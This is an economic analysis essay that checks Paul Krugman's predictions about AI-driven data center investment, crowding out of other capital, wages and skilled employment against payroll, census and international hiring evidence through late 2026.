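The staffing figure looks about right. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* counts over 500,000 workers in data processing and hosting and between 4,200 and 5,400 data centers, or roughly 90 to 120 workers per center, though some of those people work in ordinary offices. Data centers can also create jobs around them. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* finds that counties with data centers run by the big AI and cloud companies also gain telecommunications jobs, because the sites need fast fiber connections. But even if each campus supported 1,000 jobs in all, that would be less than a tenth of 11,700.

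Krugman then applied this to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend more than $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. He calculated that this capital will employ "roughly ten million fewer workers" than it would have elsewhere. Dividing $10 trillion by $700,000 gives about 14 million, so he must have made some deduction. The result would be ten million if other industries ended up with $7 trillion less capital. He may have allowed for wear on the factories and machines that companies would otherwise have built, but the free opening doesn't include this step.

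He said that unemployment won't rise by ten million, because less demand for labor pushes wages down, and at lower wages employers hire most of the people the missing capital would have employed. He gave no figure for the fall in wages. A textbook model gives a rough idea of its size (this is an illustration, not Krugman's calculation). Suppose output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital outside the data centers, L is labor and α is one third. Wages are then proportional to (K/L)^α. With about 160 million workers, K starts at about $112 trillion.

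| Share of the $10 trillion taken from other investment | Jobs that capital would have supported | Fall in wages, compared with no displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.3 million | 3.1% |
| 70% | 10 million | 2.1% |
| 50% | 7.1 million | 1.5% |
| 25% | 3.6 million | 0.7% |

Krugman's figure of ten million, which he said made even his own eyes bug out, amounts in this model to a pay loss of about 2 percent by 2032, or 0.3 percent a year. That would hurt, but it is milder than the 2022 column's warning of people earning "far less" than they had expected.

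The $700,000 is also an average over very different assets. It is so large that it almost certainly includes housing, as the official total for fixed assets does, and a finished house employs hardly anyone. If data centers mainly displace houses, far fewer permanent jobs are lost than if they displace factories. The comparison also includes only the people who work at the data center. A power station employs few people for its cost too, but the factories that use its electricity employ many more. Computing might similarly help other businesses, or it might replace their workers, and the comparison leaves out both possibilities.

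In the 2022 column, software hurt educated workers by doing their jobs. In the October argument, the harm comes from where money is invested, so it could occur even if the software never did anyone's job. It could also affect different workers, because if data centers displace house building, they reduce demand for plumbers and carpenters, whom Krugman had considered safe since the 1990s.

### Does AI displace other investment?

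All of this depends on AI spending coming at the expense of other investment. Krugman had made that case five days earlier in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), which applied to AI an argument that economists usually make about government deficits. When an economy is near full employment, a large new borrower competes for credit and drives up interest rates, so other businesses invest less. The higher rates barely affect AI companies, because their chips lose value so quickly that interest is a small part of the cost. Data centers also compete with other industries for electricity and memory chips.

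His evidence was two charts, one borrowed from the financier Steve Rattner. Construction of data centers has grown while construction of houses, offices and factories has not. Investment in computers and software has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other business investment has fallen. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that one trend caused the other. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply by early 2023 to fight inflation, which would have held back house building even without AI. Tariffs, which Krugman had offered as a rival explanation for weak graduate hiring, could also have discouraged other investment.

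He himself noted that the technology boom of the 1990s was an awkward case, because other investment rose as well. He explained that foreigners had paid for that boom by sending large amounts of money to America, and that the balance of payments shows no such surge now.

Other economists lend this some support. The Richmond Fed also applies the term "crowding out" to AI spending and sees "some evidence" of it. In Wachter and Wachter's model (*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, 2026), the prospect of an AI boom raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion the big cloud companies need for computing between 2025 and 2028. At least some of that money could have gone to other borrowers.

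Other economists think data centers have been holding the economy up. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, found almost no growth in the first half of 2025 apart from data centers (Fortune, 2025). Van Nieuwerburgh, whose figures Krugman used, told Columbia Business School that without data centers "we'd basically be in a recession right now". Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, warns in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* that bans would put many Americans out of work. In a briefing on the risk of a bust in AI spending, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute likewise describes that spending as raising demand for materials and labor.

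These claims and Krugman's rest on opposite assumptions. Subtracting data centers from growth gives a recession only if nothing would have taken their place, whereas Krugman assumes that most of the spending displaced something else. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, and which is closer depends largely on the period. If companies stopped building data centers tomorrow, builders and electricians would lose work before interest rates fell far enough to revive housing. Other investment has more time to recover over the seven years to 2032, so displacement is more plausible over Krugman's horizon than over Smith's. But Krugman said that the argument applies only near full employment. In a slump, extra spending can encourage other investment.

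### Lower wages and a possible bubble

A week after the ten-million estimate, Krugman (2026) wrote in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that AI probably wouldn't cause mass unemployment, but that wages would grow more slowly and could "conceivably" fall after inflation. He expected the labor share, already declining, to decline faster. He added that this does more harm because capital ownership is so unequal. The gains, he argued, go largely to a small, very rich group, which also becomes more powerful politically.

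This forecast is again about labor versus capital, and the free opening doesn't mention skills. It is also hard to test. If real wages rise by one percent, Krugman could say that they would have risen faster without AI, and nobody could check. A fall in real wages would be easier to observe, but he said only that it could happen.

The forecast also depends on the spending continuing. On November 12, Krugman discussed this with Furman and Jared Bernstein, who had chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. In the published conversation, *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), he said he was "surprisingly uncertain" whether AI was a bubble. The spending reminded him of the dot-com boom, when the technology was important but the companies that spent the most captured little of the gain. He also joked that the AI boom might be "a tech-bro midlife crisis". Bernstein thought it was probably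 a bubble. According to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026), he put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and said it needed $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its plans.

If the dot-com pattern repeats, customers would get much of the benefit through cheap services, and the owners of data centers would gain less than Krugman feared in his October forecast. Workers could still lose, because the money would already have gone into data centers rather than factories. But a crash in the next year or two would stop the spending long before it reached $10 trillion.

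Furman estimated that about 75 percent of data center investment was imported, and Krugman remarked that a drop in spending would therefore be felt mostly in Taiwan and Korea. That weakens Smith's warning about American jobs, at least as it applies to equipment. But Raw Story also reports that Furman credited the boom with adding 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to growth, which suggests that AI spending was not merely replacing other spending, at least in the short run.

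Furman most feared that companies might use a recession to make AI-related layoffs and then never rehire. Many people would lose their jobs at once in this scenario, whereas Krugman's primers had described a slow squeeze on wages with most people still in work. Krugman predicted that if a crash came within two years, the White House and Congress wouldn't agree on any spending to soften it.

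## What has happened to skilled jobs and pay since ChatGPT

Krugman's October 2026 forecast runs to 2032, but his 2022 column is four years old, and economists now have enough data to check most of it.

### What machines can do

Krugman's claim that machines could do a good deal of knowledge work has held up well. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

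Krugman was too cautious about AI creativity, which he thought might be a long way off. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer has checked every step of the proof. Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

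The column's claims about jobs and pay need separate evidence, because employers still have to decide whether to use systems like ChatGPT and whom to hire alongside them.

### Total employment

Krugman expected no effect on total employment. American payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as essentially no change, according to its *The Employment Situation* (2026). Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier.

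That drop makes the job market look better than it was. The labor force shrank by about a million people over the year and the number of people with jobs fell by about 120,000, so unemployment went down because fewer people were looking for work. The Bureau's separate survey of employers is slightly more positive, showing an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month over the twelve months before November.

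Total employment has clearly grown over a longer period. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports figures from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The net gain is about 3.7 million jobs, as Krugman would have expected.

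Total employment is a weak test of what AI does to skilled work, though, because the loss of 700,000 office jobs is less than half a percent of American employment. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that the loss is unusual because these industries normally add jobs.

### White-collar jobs

America has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. Burning Glass and RAISE US estimate that it would have 1.5 million more if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019.

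The size of this shortfall depends heavily on the choice of trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the Institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, had earlier estimated it at about 3 million for a similar group of industries by extending the faster growth of 2015 to 2019. He thought that even a cautious estimate would be 2 million. The fall of 700,000, or about 2 percent, is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on any trend.

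The report cautions that AI may not explain all of the missing jobs. Higher interest rates may have contributed, and many firms overhired during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. A comparison with an old trend can't separate these causes.

The timing suggests that AI didn't start the decline. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, and the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March. AI could still have kept the decline going after the other causes faded.

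These industries have produced more with fewer people, so Krugman's 2017 puzzle about slow productivity growth now applies much less to office work. But output per worker also rises when a company lets go of people it never needed, so the increase doesn't prove that software did their work.

Graduates as a group are not doing badly. In November, 2.4 percent of people with at least a bachelor's degree were unemployed, compared with 3.8 percent of those with only a high school diploma. A year earlier the rates were 2.9 and 4.4 percent, so the gap hardly changed. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, mentions a Burning Glass analysis in which the gap has narrowed, apparently over a longer period. The trouble is concentrated among the young, but the Bureau's rates by education cover only people aged 25 and over, so they leave out most new graduates.

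### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and divides them into five groups.

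Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

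Employers have mostly opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. An office can shrink without layoffs by not replacing the juniors it promotes. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, which is the opposite of what mass layoffs would produce. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

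The three economists call their results descriptive and say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap, but they tested several other explanations. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. The columns use firms that ADP has covered continuously since 2018 and since 2021.

| Other factors held constant | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
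|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. This test is weaker than it looks, because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, which is better evidence against them as the cause.

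To examine over-hiring, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at data going back to 2018. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to other jobs, and by late 2022 that gain had disappeared. The decline then continued for another 17 points, which over-hiring alone would not explain. Excluding technology firms, which did much of the over-hiring, also barely changes the results.

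Education is a more serious problem. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the estimate by half or more, and with all three factors held constant it is too imprecise to rule out zero. Exposure to AI and education overlap heavily, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. Young graduates are finding fewer jobs, as the column warned. The cause may be that AI has hurt jobs that use what people learn in college, or it may be something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, that has made young graduates less attractive to employers.

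Some exposed jobs, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk, aren't skilled jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that 11.8 percent of young workers without degrees have office support jobs, compared with 9.9 percent of young graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations with few graduates, the decline in exposed jobs extended to workers up to age 30. Krugman may therefore have misidentified the workers at risk when he asked about people with expensive educations.

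The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. ADP's clients are larger than average, and its sample has too many people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, again too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP gap has grown since then, so later survey data will be a better test.

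The strongest sign that AI is involved is that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it, but not in the same way where they mostly work with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated the two kinds of occupation using records of conversations with Claude. Among workers over 40, working with the model goes with slightly faster job growth. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain this pattern.

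### France and Canada

The French evidence is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 8, 2026 post for the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are ending too, so the change, as in America, is mainly in who gets hired.

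Comparing occupations controls for a slowdown that hits them all equally, but not for one that hits office work harder. Remote work, for example, complicates the comparison. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), which reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring for office jobs, notes that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate.

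According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from other firms in total employment. This is mildly reassuring, but firms that adopt AI early may have been growing faster to begin with, which would hide some job losses.

A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a cause that affects young people generally. In the ADP sample, by contrast, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew. A weak economy could hide an effect of AI in Canada, but the study gives no reason to assume there is one.

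According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in America and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out too late that year to explain the start of the decline.

### Skilled pay

Krugman warned that some people might earn far less than they had expected. By 2024, this hadn't happened to the average graduate. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual figures for full-time workers aged 25 and over, people with a bachelor's degree earned 68 percent more than high school graduates in 2022 and 66 percent more in 2024.

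Krugman, who worried about legal jobs in 2011, thought trades such as plumbing were safe. By the Bureau's estimates, median pay between May 2022 and May 2024 rose by about 3 percent for paralegals, to $61,010, about 5 percent for plumbers, to $62,970, and about 11 percent for lawyers, to $151,160. Prices rose by about 7 percent over those two years, so only lawyers' pay rose in real terms. Plumbers did gain a little on paralegals, as he would have predicted, but these figures predate the agents of 2026, and they are slow to reflect changes in pay because the Bureau combines three years of surveys.

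Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll records, which run to June 2026, also show little change in pay. Base salaries have moved similarly in exposed and unexposed jobs. Among people of all ages who stayed with their employer, real pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear pattern. Base salary leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so these figures could miss some of the loss. Employers also rarely cut salaries and may find it easier to hire fewer people.

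*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured how exposed each college major was to AI, based on the jobs its recent graduates used to take, and then followed later graduates' employment and earnings. The Census Bureau's summary of the paper reports that among the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

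This can be true even if salaries in exposed jobs haven't changed. A computer science graduate who would once have become a programmer and now works in a store earns much less, but programmers' average salary stays the same. The column warned about what happens to people, which the Census figures track, while ADP's figures track the pay of jobs. Graduates who enter the job market in a severe recession typically lose about 10 percent of their pay in the first year, and most of that loss fades within about seven years. The loss this time is somewhat larger. If AI is the cause, it may not fade, but it is too early to tell because the first of these graduates have been working for less than four years.

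In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) reach nearly the opposite result. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in those that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid workers lost the most, and top earners showed no significant loss. If they are right, AI is mainly hurting the pay of low-wage workers, not the skilled workers Krugman had in mind. However, low-wage workers had won unusually large raises during the labor shortage after the pandemic, and the end of that shortage could explain part of this pattern.

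The labor share has fallen. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The decline fits Krugman's later worry about capital, but it can't be used to test his warning about graduates, because the labor share combines all employees. If graduates' share of national income fell from 25 to 20 percent while other workers' share rose from 25 to 30 percent, the labor share would not change. If the labor share fell by half a point, either group could have lost the money.

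### Could AI spread expertise?

David Autor, one of the economists behind the routine-task theory, made a more hopeful argument in 2024. He thought AI could help people with some training, but not the most elite kind, make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other experts. His example was the nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs, work that only doctors used to do. He presented this as a possibility that depends on how people choose to use AI, not as a forecast.

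Autor's hope is compatible with Krugman's warning. Imagine that experts charge $120 an hour for work that assistants earning $30 an hour can't do. With AI, the assistants learn to do it well, and competition brings the price down to $60. The assistants' pay doubles, clients pay half as much, and the experts lose half the income that they spent years in expensive education to reach.

Some experiments support the first step of Autor's argument, that AI helps less skilled people most. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, who resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average with an AI assistant. Novices and weaker agents improved most, while the best agents got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023),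 by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, found the reverse among small business owners in Kenya. Advice from an AI mentor raised the results of the stronger owners by about 15 percent and lowered those of the weaker ones by about 8 percent. Autor's argument is about work that requires judgment, which business owners need to decide which suggestions are worth following, while support agents can follow a suggested reply.

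The payroll data don't yet show AI opening expert jobs to more people. If it were, employment in those jobs should grow, particularly among beginners, and pay should fall. In occupations exposed to AI, beginners' employment has fallen and base pay has hardly moved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from books and lectures but makes what they learn on the job more valuable, which would favor experienced workers.

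Customer support is the hardest case for Autor's argument. AI helped novices catch up more in this occupation than in any other, yet SIEPR uses it to illustrate the fall in young people's employment, while older support workers have kept their jobs. When AI makes new agents almost as good as veterans, a company can answer the same number of calls with fewer new agents.
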